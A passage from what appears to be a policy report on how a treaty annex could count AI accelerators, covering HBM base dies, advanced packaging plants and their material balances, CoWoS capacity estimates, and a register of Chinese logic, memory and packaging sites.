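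Each stack has one base die, whether it has 8 layers or 16. If TSMC delivered a million base dies to SK hynix and SK hynix declared 900,000 stacks, it would have to account for the other 100,000 as scrap or stock. TSMC's delivery record would provide outside evidence, which is missing for transfers between SK hynix's own fab and stacking site. The same check would be weaker for Samsung, which makes its own base dies.

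Custom base dies will make such records more sensitive. The SK hynix prospectus describes base dies designed for particular customers, and Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) mention customers for customised HBM4E. If a base die fits only one company's accelerator, the order for it reveals roughly how many accelerators that company plans to make. The confidentiality rules for accelerator wafers could also cover these orders.

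Customers may also move some computing circuits from the processor into the base die. The annex could still count the base die as a memory part because it sits at the bottom of a stack. Otherwise, a B300-like package with two processor dies and eight custom base dies might be recorded as ten logic dies, which would distort the conversion from wafers to accelerators.

### Other stacked memory

Makers could avoid a definition that named only HBM by using similar memory under another name. The closest candidate is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks NAND dies instead of DRAM and is in SK hynix's product plans. Flash holds far more data in the same space, but it writes slowly and wears out. It could store the fixed weights of a deployed model, but it is poorly suited to training, which constantly changes the weights. For now, it is more likely to reduce the amount of HBM an accelerator needs than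 to replace HBM.

The via test would miss high-bandwidth flash for the same reason it misses base dies. A bandwidth-density test would catch it if the annex applied the test to any stacked memory. That would add companies to the list, because the five firms that hold over 90% of the NAND market, according to the prospectus, include Kioxia and Sandisk, which make no HBM. A treaty could require registration of their fabs only once one of them began volume production of a stack above the threshold.

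Chipmakers could also bond DRAM directly on top of the logic die. Memory makers would then have no separate stack to sell, and the packaging plant would become the stacking site. The bandwidth test would still work if the annex used the area of the bonded chip. For a chip of 800 square millimetres, any memory faster than 1,600 gigabytes a second would exceed the limit, and a single HBM4 stack already delivers more than that. But inspectors could no longer count delivered stacks, and would have to compare DRAM wafers directly with finished accelerators.

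Ordinary memory can also partly replace HBM. A designer could surround a processor with GDDR7 chips, each of which falls well below both thresholds. Nine of them would match the bandwidth of one HBM3E stack, and about 74 would match the eight stacks in a B300. Fitting that many around one processor would be impractical, so the designer would have to accept much less bandwidth. Lowering the density limit to cover GDDR7 would also cover the memory in gaming PCs. Declarations by logic fabs and packaging plants are a better way to cover accelerators that use GDDR7 or have no separate memory.

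## Advanced packaging plants

Different companies, often in different countries, make HBM stacks and logic dies. An advanced packaging plant joins them into the first object that an inspector could recognise as an accelerator. Before the plant fits the lid on a B300, an inspector could see two large dies with eight memory stacks beside them, a layout that no phone chip has. Once the package is sealed, identifying it would require an X-ray or an electrical test.

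Accelerator production can also be estimated much more precisely from packaging output than from fab output. In the earlier example, 1,000 fab wafers could become between 14,000 and 24,000 B300s, depending on how many dies worked. A packaging plant receives dies that have already passed their tests, and most of the packages it assembles work. If a packaging wafer holds 16 accelerators, as in Nvidia's film of B200 production, 1,000 wafers give 15,200 accelerators at a 95% yield and 15,840 at 99%. The plant can also count finished units directly.

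### The whole process and part of it

CoWoS has two stages, which different companies can do. The chip-on-wafer stage produces separate assemblies of dies, HBM and interposer, and the on-substrate stage turns each assembly into a finished package. TSMC does the first stage for most leading accelerators and passes part of the second to OSATs. DQ India's *TSMC reportedly fast-tracks US packaging plants for 2H26 construction, 2028 production* describes a similar division for Arizona, where TSMC would initially do the chip-on-wafer stage and Amkor the on-substrate stage.

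This division could make a declaration count the same accelerator twice. If TSMC sends 1,000 assemblies to ASE and both companies declare 1,000 units, the total is 2,000. The simplest remedy is for the first plant to declare assemblies and the second to declare packages, with only packages counted in the world total. Comparing the two declarations would also show whether any assemblies are missing. If TSMC declares 1,000 shipped and ASE declares 950 received, someone has to explain the other 50, since each assembly already contains all the parts that do the computing.

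The annex also needs a definition that does not depend on one company's method. TSMC sells three versions of CoWoS: one with a silicon interposer, one with an interposer made of thin wiring layers, and one that sets small silicon links into such layers. Blackwell uses the third. Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) has no full interposer. It puts the silicon links inside the substrate and mounts the dies directly on top. A rule about silicon interposers would miss EMIB and at least one version of CoWoS. Covering any plant able to put HBM and a logic die in the same package would include all these methods, as well as Samsung's equivalent, I-Cube.

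### The register of packaging plants

TSMC gives addresses for seven "Advanced Backend Fabs" in Taiwan, numbered 1 to 8 without a 4, but does not say what each one makes. *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) counts 11 operating plants because it splits two of the seven into three buildings each.

The OSATs' accelerator packaging sites are harder to identify because ASE, which owns SPIL, and Amkor also package thousands of ordinary chips and do not publish which building fills an accelerator order. The register therefore lists the most likely sites for December 2026. It labels TSMC's plants AP, for advanced packaging.

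| Site | Place | Accelerator work | Other output |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC AP8 | Tainan, Taiwan | CoWoS | None known |
| TSMC AP6 (three buildings) | Zhunan, Taiwan | CoWoS; stacking of logic dies | Phone packages; testing |
| TSMC AP5 | Taichung, Taiwan | Probably CoWoS | Unclear |
| TSMC AP3 | Longtan, Taiwan | Probably CoWoS | Phone packages |
| TSMC AP1 | Hsinchu, Taiwan | Possibly CoWoS | Unclear |
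| TSMC AP2 (three buildings) | Tainan, Taiwan | Possibly CoWoS | Unclear |
| TSMC AP7 | Chiayi, Taiwan | Planned | Apple packages |
| ASE | Kaohsiung, Taiwan | Mainly on-substrate | Many ordinary packages |
| SPIL | Taichung, possibly Changhua, Taiwan | On-substrate; some chip-on-wafer | Many ordinary packages |
| Amkor | Incheon, South Korea | On-substrate; some chip-on-wafer | Phone and car chips |
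| Intel | Rio Rancho, US; possibly Penang, Malaysia | Whole process (EMIB), few accelerators so far | PC and server processors |
| Samsung | Cheonan, South Korea | Whole process (I-Cube), small volume | HBM stacks |

TSMC's CoWoS plants can do both stages, though they send some assemblies elsewhere for the second. The register lists 12 to 14 campuses owned by five corporate groups, including seven campuses owned by TSMC. Cheonan is also on the HBM register, so a combined list should count it only once. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that outsourced assembly and test (OSAT) companies are adding capacity, so the number of sites that do only part of the process will probably grow.

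AP8 is a single entry, but it could account for a large share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. Tom's Hardware expects the plant to exceed 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026, which would be between 29% and 44% of TSMC's total, depending on which estimate of the total is right. TSMC converted the plant from a liquid-crystal display factory.

### Estimates of CoWoS capacity

Estimates of that total vary widely. Epoch AI took its range of 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026 from the trade press. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000. The brokerage Mizuho raised its 2026 forecast from 120,000 to 140,000, as Atkinson (2026) reported in *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能*. Chen (2026) cites "market chatter" for the 2027 figure in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*.

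The last column below shows how many accelerators each figure would allow if every wafer held 16 B300s and 98% of them worked.

| Date | CoWoS wafers a month | Source | Maximum B300s a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI | 0.5–0.6 million |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI | 1.0–1.2 million |
| End of 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | Epoch AI | 1.4–1.7 million |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | AsiaAI.FYI | 2.0 million |
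| 2026 | 140,000 | Mizuho | 2.2 million |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Chen | At least 3.1 million |

The later estimates are higher, so some of the disagreement may only reflect TSMC's faster expansion. Analysts may also differ on whether to include lines at OSATs. TSMC has published a growth rate for its CoWoS capacity but not the starting capacity. Tom's Hardware reports the rate as 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or nearly 19-fold in total. If capacity reaches the rumoured 200,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027, it would have been about 10,600 at the end of 2022. That is plausible given Epoch AI's figure of 13,000 to 16,000 for the end of 2023, so the rumour is at least consistent with TSMC's growth rate.

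The higher figures for 2026 would also raise the earlier estimate of accelerators' share of leading-edge logic wafers. If packaging capacity grew from 70,000 to 135,000 wafers a month during the year, instead of by 43%, the same method would give a share of about 21%, up from about 16%.

Actual output must be well below the maximum in the table. If all of Mizuho's 140,000 wafers carried B300s, they would need 17.9 million HBM stacks a month. At the 25 stacks per HBM wafer used earlier, that is about 717,000 HBM wafers, nearly three times TrendForce's estimate of HBM capacity at the end of 2024. Memory makers have expanded since then, but probably not that much. Some of the CoWoS capacity must therefore go to chips with less memory or to larger packages, or stand idle.

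Larger packages are a particular problem for declarations of capacity in wafers. According to 张, Wei told analysts in October that the company was mass-producing packages five mask fields in size. An interposer that size covers about 4,300 square millimetres, so a wafer holds about a dozen at most. A wafer with fewer accelerators may not provide less computing power, because each accelerator may contain more dies. A packaging plant should therefore declare the number of packages of each type, with the dies and stacks in each, and give wafers only as a measure of capacity.

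While packaging is scarce, though, capacity is a fair guide to output. Wei told analysts in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth (TSMC, 2026). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that it was still short in the third quarter. An inspector could therefore expect a declared line to be nearly full, and would have reason to ask about one that reported output well below capacity.

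### A material balance for finished accelerators

A packaging plant can account for its dies and stacks much as a memory maker can, but its suppliers' delivery records provide an outside check on both. Samsung is the exception because it could supply its own plant with both dies and stacks.

For the yield, Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, gives a figure for CoWoS in general. Epoch AI uses 95 to 99% for the older version with a silicon interposer and a lower yield for the one in Blackwell. A plant that wants 1,000 good B300s at a yield of 98% has to start 1,000 ÷ 0.98, or about 1,020. Each needs two dies and eight stacks:

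| Packaging yield | Packages started | Logic dies used | HBM stacks used | Packages scrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,010 | 2,020 | 8,081 | 10 |
| 98% | 1,020 | 2,041 | 8,163 | 20 |
| 95% | 1,053 | 2,105 | 8,421 | 53 |

At a 98% yield, the plant uses 41 more dies and 163 more stacks than its 1,000 good packages contain, enough for about 20 more accelerators. If the plant declared that yield but scrapped nothing, it could remove those 20 accelerators and its declaration would still balance.

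Twenty accelerators are not worth much concern, but the allowance grows with output. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025. Some held older and smaller accelerators, but if all of them had held B300s, the year's balance would have been:

| Entry | Packages | Logic dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 6,032,000 | 12,064,000 | 48,256,000 |
| Good | 5,911,000 | 11,823,000 | 47,291,000 |
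| Scrapped | 121,000 | 241,000 | 965,000 |

The scrapped packages would fill about 24 hidden sites of 5,000 accelerators each. Most will have genuinely failed, so a plant could not divert all of them, but it could overstate how many failed. If the true yield were 99% and the plants declared 98%, they could divert about 60,000 working accelerators a year.

Inspectors could narrow this gap by having the plants keep failed packages for inspection. At 121,000 a year, or about 330 a day across all the plants, there are few enough to store every one until an inspector has checked it. An X-ray would show whether each contains two dies and eight stacks. An electrical test on a random sample would show whether the packages had failed or the plant had set good ones aside to collect later. Inspectors could then watch the plant crush them. This check would hardly be practical at a logic fab, which scraps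 far more dies, each worth much less.

Manufacturers can also give each die and memory stack an electronic identity that test equipment reads, and a plant could record which dies and stacks went into each package. If the plant then hid a good package under the serial number of a failed one, the parts inside would not match the record. The record would also let inspectors match a scrapped package to the foundry's and memory maker's deliveries without learning the fab's yield.

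Inventory may be a larger source of error than scrap. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80% of inventory to GPUs and assumes that HBM makes up about half of the raw materials for GPUs. On those figures, Nvidia held about $1.4 billion of HBM, which is 6% of what it used in 2025 and three times the 2% scrap allowance. The balance would therefore need a physical count of HBM stacks in storage at the start and end of each period, including stacks that Nvidia owns but keeps in other companies' warehouses.

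### Chiayi and other plants with mixed output

AP7 in Chiayi is the hardest TSMC site to classify. In *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美*, 赵 (2026) reports that it will first make a wafer-level package for Apple and later add CoWoS and SoIC, TSMC's method of stacking logic dies directly on one another. 赵 writes that volume production starts in June 2026, but also that equipment is still being installed in the first two buildings, with steady output in 2027. Both dates may be partly right. TrendForce reported in December 2025 that the second building would start in 2026 and the first only in 2027, because builders had found archaeological remains under it.

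As with logic fabs, the annex could use either a product test or a capability test. A product test would exempt Chiayi until its first CoWoS line started, while a capability test would bring Apple's packages under a treaty on AI chips. Apple would object to that, with some justification.

The first delivery of HBM would be a clearer trigger. Apple's phone packages use ordinary low-power DRAM, so TSMC's Chiayi plant won't need HBM until it starts packaging accelerators or very similar products. TSMC could register the site now, declare zero accelerators, and notify inspectors before it accepts its first HBM delivery. The supplier, whether SK hynix, Samsung or Micron, would also have a record of that delivery. The declaration would not cover Apple's packages, though inspectors would visit occasionally to confirm that no HBM was on the site.

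The trigger works less well for SoIC, because TSMC can stack the dies of an AMD MI350 in one building and attach the HBM in another. Tom's Hardware reports that one Chiayi building may add about 12,000 SoIC wafers a month. A site that only stacked logic dies would handle the most valuable part of an accelerator without receiving HBM. It would have to declare the stacked dies it sent to each CoWoS plant, just as a fab declares its deliveries.

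AP6 in Zhunan already handles a mix of products. When it opened, Taiwan News reported that TSMC could shift its capacity between CoWoS, SoIC, phone packaging and testing, and that the plant could process over a million wafers a year. That is more than 83,000 a month, which is close to the low estimate for all of TSMC's CoWoS because it includes every process in the building. The plant's capacity is therefore nearly useless as a measure of its accelerator output, but separating the products would be far easier than in a logic fab because the inspector could look for HBM instead of comparing masks.

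Even the CoWoS lines are becoming less specialised in accelerators. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Mizuho raised its forecast because of demand for server processors, and that Morgan Stanley expects the same demand to increase AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027. Treating all CoWoS wafers as accelerators will therefore overestimate accelerator production by a growing margin. A declaration by package type avoids this error, at least as long as server processors don't use HBM. If they start to, the annex will have to specify whether a processor with HBM counts as an accelerator.

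### Would a declaration by packaging plants be enough?

If a treaty could require output figures from only one stage of production, that stage should be packaging. The list of plants is short, their product is recognisable and their yield is high. But a declaration limited to these plants would have three gaps, the most serious being that it would do little to reveal an undeclared plant.

Packaging needs no EUV machines, and TSMC's conversion of AP8 shows that an existing factory can be turned into a packaging plant. Chen puts delivery times for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more, whereas a fab takes years to build. A secret plant could also be very small. A line processing 100 wafers a month, 1/400 of AP8's expected rate, could finish about 18,800 B300s a year at a yield of 98%. A new operator would probably do worse at first, but even half that number would fill a hidden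 site nearly twice the size of the one Scher and Thiergart considered.

Such a line would be hard to find by looking for the packaging work itself, but much easier to find by tracking its supplies. It would need 38,400 working logic dies and 153,600 HBM stacks a year. If foundries and memory makers declared what they shipped and to whom, those parts would have to appear as deliveries to an unregistered address or as false scrap in someone's accounts. Without these declarations, a known plant could cheat almost as easily by leaving both the parts and the finished accelerators out of its books.

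A list of advanced packaging plants would also miss accelerators that do not use advanced packaging. An ordinary assembly plant could package Groq's first chip, which had no HBM, or a processor that uses graphics memory instead. Hundreds of plants can do this work, and adding them all would lose the advantage of a short list. It is better to count these chips at logic fabs, since each chip still needs a large die or many small ones.

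The count also stops when the package leaves the plant. TSMC follows its products further for commercial reasons. Wei told analysts in July that the company checks the progress of AI data centres, including their buildings, locations and racks, to make sure its chips will not sit in inventory. A treaty could require a packaging plant to name the recipient of each shipment, but a chip registry would have to track the accelerators after that.

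The best arrangement would count mainly at packaging plants and require less of the sites upstream. Logic fabs and HBM stacking sites would report the accelerator parts they deliver to each packaging plant. They would keep lot records and yields on site, where inspectors could examine them if the deliveries did not match the finished packages.

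## Chinese logic, memory and packaging sites

Accounts of a concentrated accelerator supply chain usually leave out Chinese manufacturers. Koopmanschap and Barten's list of producers includes none, and Epoch AI's component estimates cover only American designers and non-Chinese suppliers. The omission makes little difference to estimates of world output, because Chinese companies make only a few per cent of the world's AI computing power. But a declaration is meant to cover every producer, and the Chinese part of the list is the hardest to write. SMIC, China's largest foundry, does not disclose where it makes its most advanced chips, whereas TSMC publishes the addresses and processes of its fabs.

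### Logic fabs

SMIC makes the dies for most new Chinese accelerators. Its main customer for these dies is Huawei, the phone and telecoms company, which designs the Ascend series and accounts for about 80% of China's AI chip output by computing power. The newest Ascend, the 950, uses SMIC's N+3 process. Epoch AI gives N+3's density as 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half that of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin.

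SMIC's N+3 process has no nanometre figure in its name, and analysts disagree on whether it is a 7, 6 or 5 nm process. An annex that covered "5 nm or finer" might therefore leave out all of SMIC's accelerator production, so a register of Chinese fabs has to cover 7 nm and finer.

SMIC's public statements are of little help. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC's co-chief executive described demand for "AI-related chips" in terms of power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, none of which is an accelerator. The evidence that SMIC makes Ascend dies comes from analysts, for example in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024). The most likely site is SMIC South in Shanghai, a subsidiary that SMIC set up for processes of 14 nm and finer. SMIC also has large fabs in Beijing, so there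 may be a second site there.

Hua Hong, another Shanghai foundry group, may be a second producer of 7 nm-class chips. *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* (heise online) says that Hua Hong can now make them and expects to produce several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. The line belongs to its subsidiary Huali, and the GPU designer Biren is reportedly exploring its use, according to domain-b's *China's No. 2 chipmaker prepares 7nm process as Beijing pushes semiconductor self-reliance*. However, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, August 2026) still called SMIC China's only 7 nm-class foundry. A small Hua Hong line probably exists, though nobody has yet identified an accelerator made on it.

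The remaining candidates are companies with reported links to Huawei. In *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, Tsai and Li cite South Korean media reports that Huawei controls seven companies with 11 fabs. Officially, local governments own or back most of these companies. A Shenzhen city fund owns PXW, PST and SwaySure, while state-asset agencies in Qingdao and Dongguan oversee SiEn and Guangmao.

The figure of 11 is doubtful. Tsai and Li count five fabs at SiEn and two each at PXW and PST, and cite a count of three at SwaySure from satellite analysis. That makes 12 before including any in Dongguan or at JHICC, a memory maker in Fujian. They also relay a claim that at least five of the fabs can make chips finer than 7 nm, which is hard to believe when SMIC, with far more experience, has barely got that far. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026),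 citing Nikkei, more cautiously describes PXW as a base for Huawei's research and pilot lines, and Guangmao as only aiming to make chips finer than 10 nm.

TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025) cites an August 2025 Financial Times report that one plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production that year and two more in 2026. Together, the plants could exceed the capacity of SMIC's comparable lines, according to The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*. In February 2026, Nikkei still put China's output at 7 nm and finer at under 20,000 wafers, apparently per month, so the first plant had probably contributed little by then.

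### Memory and packaging

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has 300 mm fabs in Hefei and Beijing but has not disclosed which makes HBM dies. Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT will assign 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. According to a Korean report relayed in Wccftech's *China Largest Memory Manufacturer CXMT Plans to Allocate a Large Chunk*, CXMT plans to assign about 60,000. The lower figure seems safer because CXMT had to postpone its HBM3 to the second half of the year, according to Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*.

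Stacking may take place in a third city, Shanghai. CXMT's parent company planned a $2.4 billion HBM packaging plant there that would start production by mid-2026, according to 3DTested's *Chinese memory maker gets $2.4 billion to build HBM for AI processors*. CXMT listed on the Shanghai stock exchange's Star Market in July, according to Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026), so its filings may eventually be a better source on its sites than the press.

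Three smaller companies are less advanced. Epoch AI assumes that XMC in Wuhan makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. JHICC is developing the older HBM2 and was still in early verification in January, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). Asia Business Daily reports that SwaySure is researching how to stack HBM.

A test based on the number of through-silicon vias would suit these companies better than one based on the DRAM process. HBM2 has enough vias to qualify even if JHICC makes it on an old process. A company also cannot change the via count by renaming the product, whereas Patel and colleagues report that CXMT relabelled a 17 or 18.5 nm process as 19 nm after the American definition changed.

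Packaging is the least documented stage. Epoch AI names JCET, Tongfu and Huatian as China's experienced packaging companies but does not link any of their plants to Ascend. SJ Semiconductor, which began as a joint venture between SMIC and JCET, is also a candidate because it offers packages with silicon interposers. At least one Chinese plant must be joining Ascend dies to HBM, but its address is not public.

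### The register of Chinese-owned sites

In the table, "listing" means the company is on the US Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security specially designated 16 listed organisations as making, or at risk of making, advanced chips. They include PXW, JHICC, SwaySure and several SMIC affiliates, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A listing shows what American officials suspected, which is weaker evidence than a product. The register leaves out foreign-owned plants in China.

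| Company | Place | Relevant work | Status, December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Shanghai; possibly Beijing | Ascend and phone dies, 7 nm class | Volume | Trade reporting; location inferred |
| Hua Hong (Huali) | Shanghai | 7 nm logic | Small volume at most | Trade reporting |
| PXW | Shenzhen | Research and pilot lines for Huawei | Pilot | Listing; trade reporting |
| PST | Shenzhen | Phone chips | Unclear | Listing; trade reporting |
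| Guangmao | Dongguan | Logic finer than 10 nm | In preparation | Trade reporting |
| SiEn | Qingdao | Chips for connected devices | No accelerators known | Listing; trade reporting |
| Disputed | Guanlan, Shenzhen | 7 nm logic or DRAM | Unclear | Satellite images; trade reporting |
| CXMT | Hefei; Beijing | DRAM, including HBM dies | HBM output growing | Trade reporting |
| CXMT's parent | Shanghai | HBM stacking | Due by mid-2026 | Trade reporting |
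| XMC | Wuhan | HBM | Small volume | Listing; output inferred |
| JHICC | Fujian | HBM2 | Development | Listing; trade reporting |
| SwaySure | Shenzhen | DRAM; HBM stacking | HBM in research | Listing; trade reporting |
| JCET | Jiangyin | Advanced packaging | Accelerator work unconfirmed | Company exhibit; inference |
| SJ Semiconductor | Jiangyin | Advanced packaging | Accelerator work unconfirmed | Inference |
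| Tongfu | Nantong | Advanced packaging | Accelerator work unconfirmed | Inference |
| Huatian | Tianshui | Advanced packaging | Accelerator work unconfirmed | Inference |

The places given for the packaging companies are their home cities, and the relevant plants could be elsewhere.

### How many accelerators China makes

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. This matches the number that the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expects to ship. Epoch AI arrived at the total by working out how many accelerators each source of memory could support:

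| Accelerator | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Ordinary DRAM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The smuggling figures are the least reliable. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls the result speculative. Huawei's projections include dies already in stock, according to IEEE ComSoc, so they are also an imperfect check.

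China's share of output depends heavily on whether one counts packages or computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, so Huawei's 1.5 million would be about 20% of the two companies' combined total. But Huawei's accelerators have the computing power of only 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's are equivalent to 23 million. By that measure Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extreme of Epoch AI's range. If a treaty capped the number of packages, China would therefore lose much less computing power than the United States for each package given up.

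If Huawei makes 80% of China's total, all Chinese companies together make the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. That is 4.6% of the combined Chinese and Nvidia total. China's share of world output must be lower, because Google, Amazon and AMD also have accelerators made for them. If Nvidia accounts for 60% of non-Chinese output, China's share is about 3%. Even using Epoch AI's extreme figure, it would not exceed 7%.

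Some of this output does not come from Chinese fabs. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK hynix. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million TSMC chips through front companies. Chinese firms also bought about 13 million HBM stacks before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. A Chinese packaging plant could therefore truthfully declare accelerators whose dies no Chinese fab had declared. The first declaration would have to include parts already in storage for the material balance to add up.

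### Which component is the bottleneck

Epoch AI considers HBM the bottleneck, but Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, point to SMIC's logic wafers. A rough calculation suggests that HBM limits Huawei, while logic capacity may limit its rivals.

Huawei's 1.07 million Ascend 950s each need two dies of about 400 square millimetres, and a wafer has room for roughly 140. In Epoch AI's illustration of SMIC's yields, 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect density, about 35% of the Ascend dies would work, or 50 per wafer. If 80% of packages succeed, the year's Ascend 950s need about 53,500 wafers, or 4,500 a month. Phones probably need more, since 40 million of the 137-square-millimetre processors a year would take about 10,000 wafers a month.

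Together these come to nearly 15,000 wafers a month. If Nikkei's figure of under 20,000 is right, little remains for the other designers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, which would leave plenty for them. The estimates may differ partly because one measures output and the other capacity. On either estimate Huawei should have enough logic wafers, but there is only enough Chinese HBM for 240,000 of its accelerators.

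Because of the shortage, half of Huawei's output this year is the 950PR, which appears to have no HBM. If a packaging plant had to register only when it first received HBM, it could assemble all 750,000 of these chips without being listed in the annex. A threshold based on transistor count would cover them, since 800 square millimetres of N+3 logic holds about 90 billion transistors, three times the limit in the American foundry rule.

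### Why production spreads over more sites

SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it prints its finest layers with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Because these cannot draw such fine lines in a single exposure, SMIC has to split the pattern and expose the layer several times, with extra etching and deposition in between. In the earlier example, 20 EUV machines could finish 2,000 wafers a day. If each layer took four exposures at the same speed, 20 DUV machines would finish only 500. To reach 2,000, the fab would need four times as many lithography machines and more floor space.

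Inspectors also can't identify SMIC's 7 nm lines by their lithography machines, because ordinary 28 nm fabs use the same DUV machines. A fab with EUV machines, by contrast, almost certainly makes advanced chips.

Low yields further increase the number of wafers needed. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. A wafer with room for 60 B300-sized dies would give about seven good ones, compared with 30 to 51 at the TSMC yields used earlier. This is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950.

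Sanctions have also encouraged companies to put new fabs under new names. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that Huawei might be buying and building plants through other companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*. Patel and colleagues describe Pengjin, an unlisted start-up, building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, which was already on the Entity List. Pengjin could import nearly all the equipment that PXW could not. SMIC similarly had two fabs joined by a wafer bridge, an overhead track that carries wafers between buildings. Only one of the fabs was on the list, because the other officially ran only older processes.

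Patel and colleagues conclude that officials cannot add companies to the Entity List as fast as others can found new ones. About five weeks after their article, the Bureau of Industry and Security added SwaySure, SiEn and PST in *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), but PST had already had time to build next to SMIC.

### The disputed fab at Guanlan

Three chip sites have gone up since 2022 in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China* recounts how the Financial Times used satellite images, visits near the sites and unnamed sources to identify Huawei as the key player behind all three. According to TrendForce's summary, one is Huawei's own fab for 7 nm phone and Ascend chips, and the other two are run by the start-ups SwaySure and SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking equipment.

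Tsai and Li's sources think the supposed Huawei fab probably belongs to SwaySure. SwaySure makes DRAM, so the dispute is about what the fab makes as well as who owns it. Huawei has denied any connection with the two start-ups and told the Financial Times it had no plans for its own plants. In July 2026, *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) reported that Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government were building a memory fab in Shenzhen. Huawei still denies running any, according to TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel and Nvidia in the dust*.

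If an annex listed fabs by company, an entry for "Huawei's fab at Guanlan" would have no declarant, because Huawei says it has no such fab. An entry for SwaySure would cover the right building if Tsai and Li's sources are correct. If the Financial Times is correct, the same entry would cover the memory plant next door and miss the fab making Ascend dies. Naming the Shenzhen fund that owns SwaySure would help only if the fund also owned the disputed building.

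A list of map coordinates for all three sites would cover the fab whoever owned it, and would also cover an equipment maker that has no chip output to declare. Like any list of named sites, it would leave out those built later.

A criterion could cover any fab able to make logic at 7 nm or finer, or DRAM with more than 3,000 vias per die, whatever name the fab operates under. The Guanlan fab would have to be declared if it made Ascend dies or HBM, but not if it made only ordinary memory for cars. The operator would know which it made, though outsiders might not.

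The criterion could miss a fab that has not yet started production. The Financial Times expected the fab to need at least another year before it was fully operational, partly because Huawei planned to use untested Chinese equipment. The equivalent American test applies to a facility where production of advanced chips "occurs", which would exclude a fab still installing its machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security addresses this by also naming companies that are at risk of making such chips. A treaty could cover unfinished fabs by starting the duty to declare when the first lithography machine arrives. It could also include a short list of disputed addresses and require the state to declare each one or explain why it does not qualify.

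### The count

The lower bound includes only the sites current production requires: one SMIC campus, one CXMT campus that makes and stacks HBM, and one packaging plant. The upper bound includes every candidate in the register. It counts the Guanlan fab as a separate Huawei site and assumes one relevant campus for each packaging company.

| Stage | Firms | Campuses |
|---|---|---|
| Logic at 7 nm or finer | 1 to 7 | 1 to 8 |
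| HBM, including stacking | 1 to 4 | 1 to 6 |
| Advanced packaging | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Total | 3 to 15 | 3 to 18 |

If Huawei controls all the companies that Tsai and Li attribute to it, the upper bound falls from 15 firms to nine, but the number of campuses stays the same. The logic campuses contain between one and 15 fab buildings in total, and the upper figure includes five reported at SiEn. Outside China, 11 campuses produce logic chips in volume at 7 nm or finer, so the Chinese sites bring the world total to between 12 and 19. Several of the Chinese sites included in the upper figure have not yet made an accelerator die.

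## Substrate makers, test houses and server assemblers

The registers so far come to 24 to 29 campuses outside China, counting each of Samsung's shared sites once. But a finished AI server also depends on companies that make package substrates, test chips and assemble boards and racks. The draft treaty includes testing and assembly in its monitoring. Listing every site that does such work could add hundreds of entries, so the annex needs a test for where to stop. Four questions provide one:

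1. Must every accelerator pass through this kind of site?
2. Could an inspector there recognise an accelerator, or a part made only for one?
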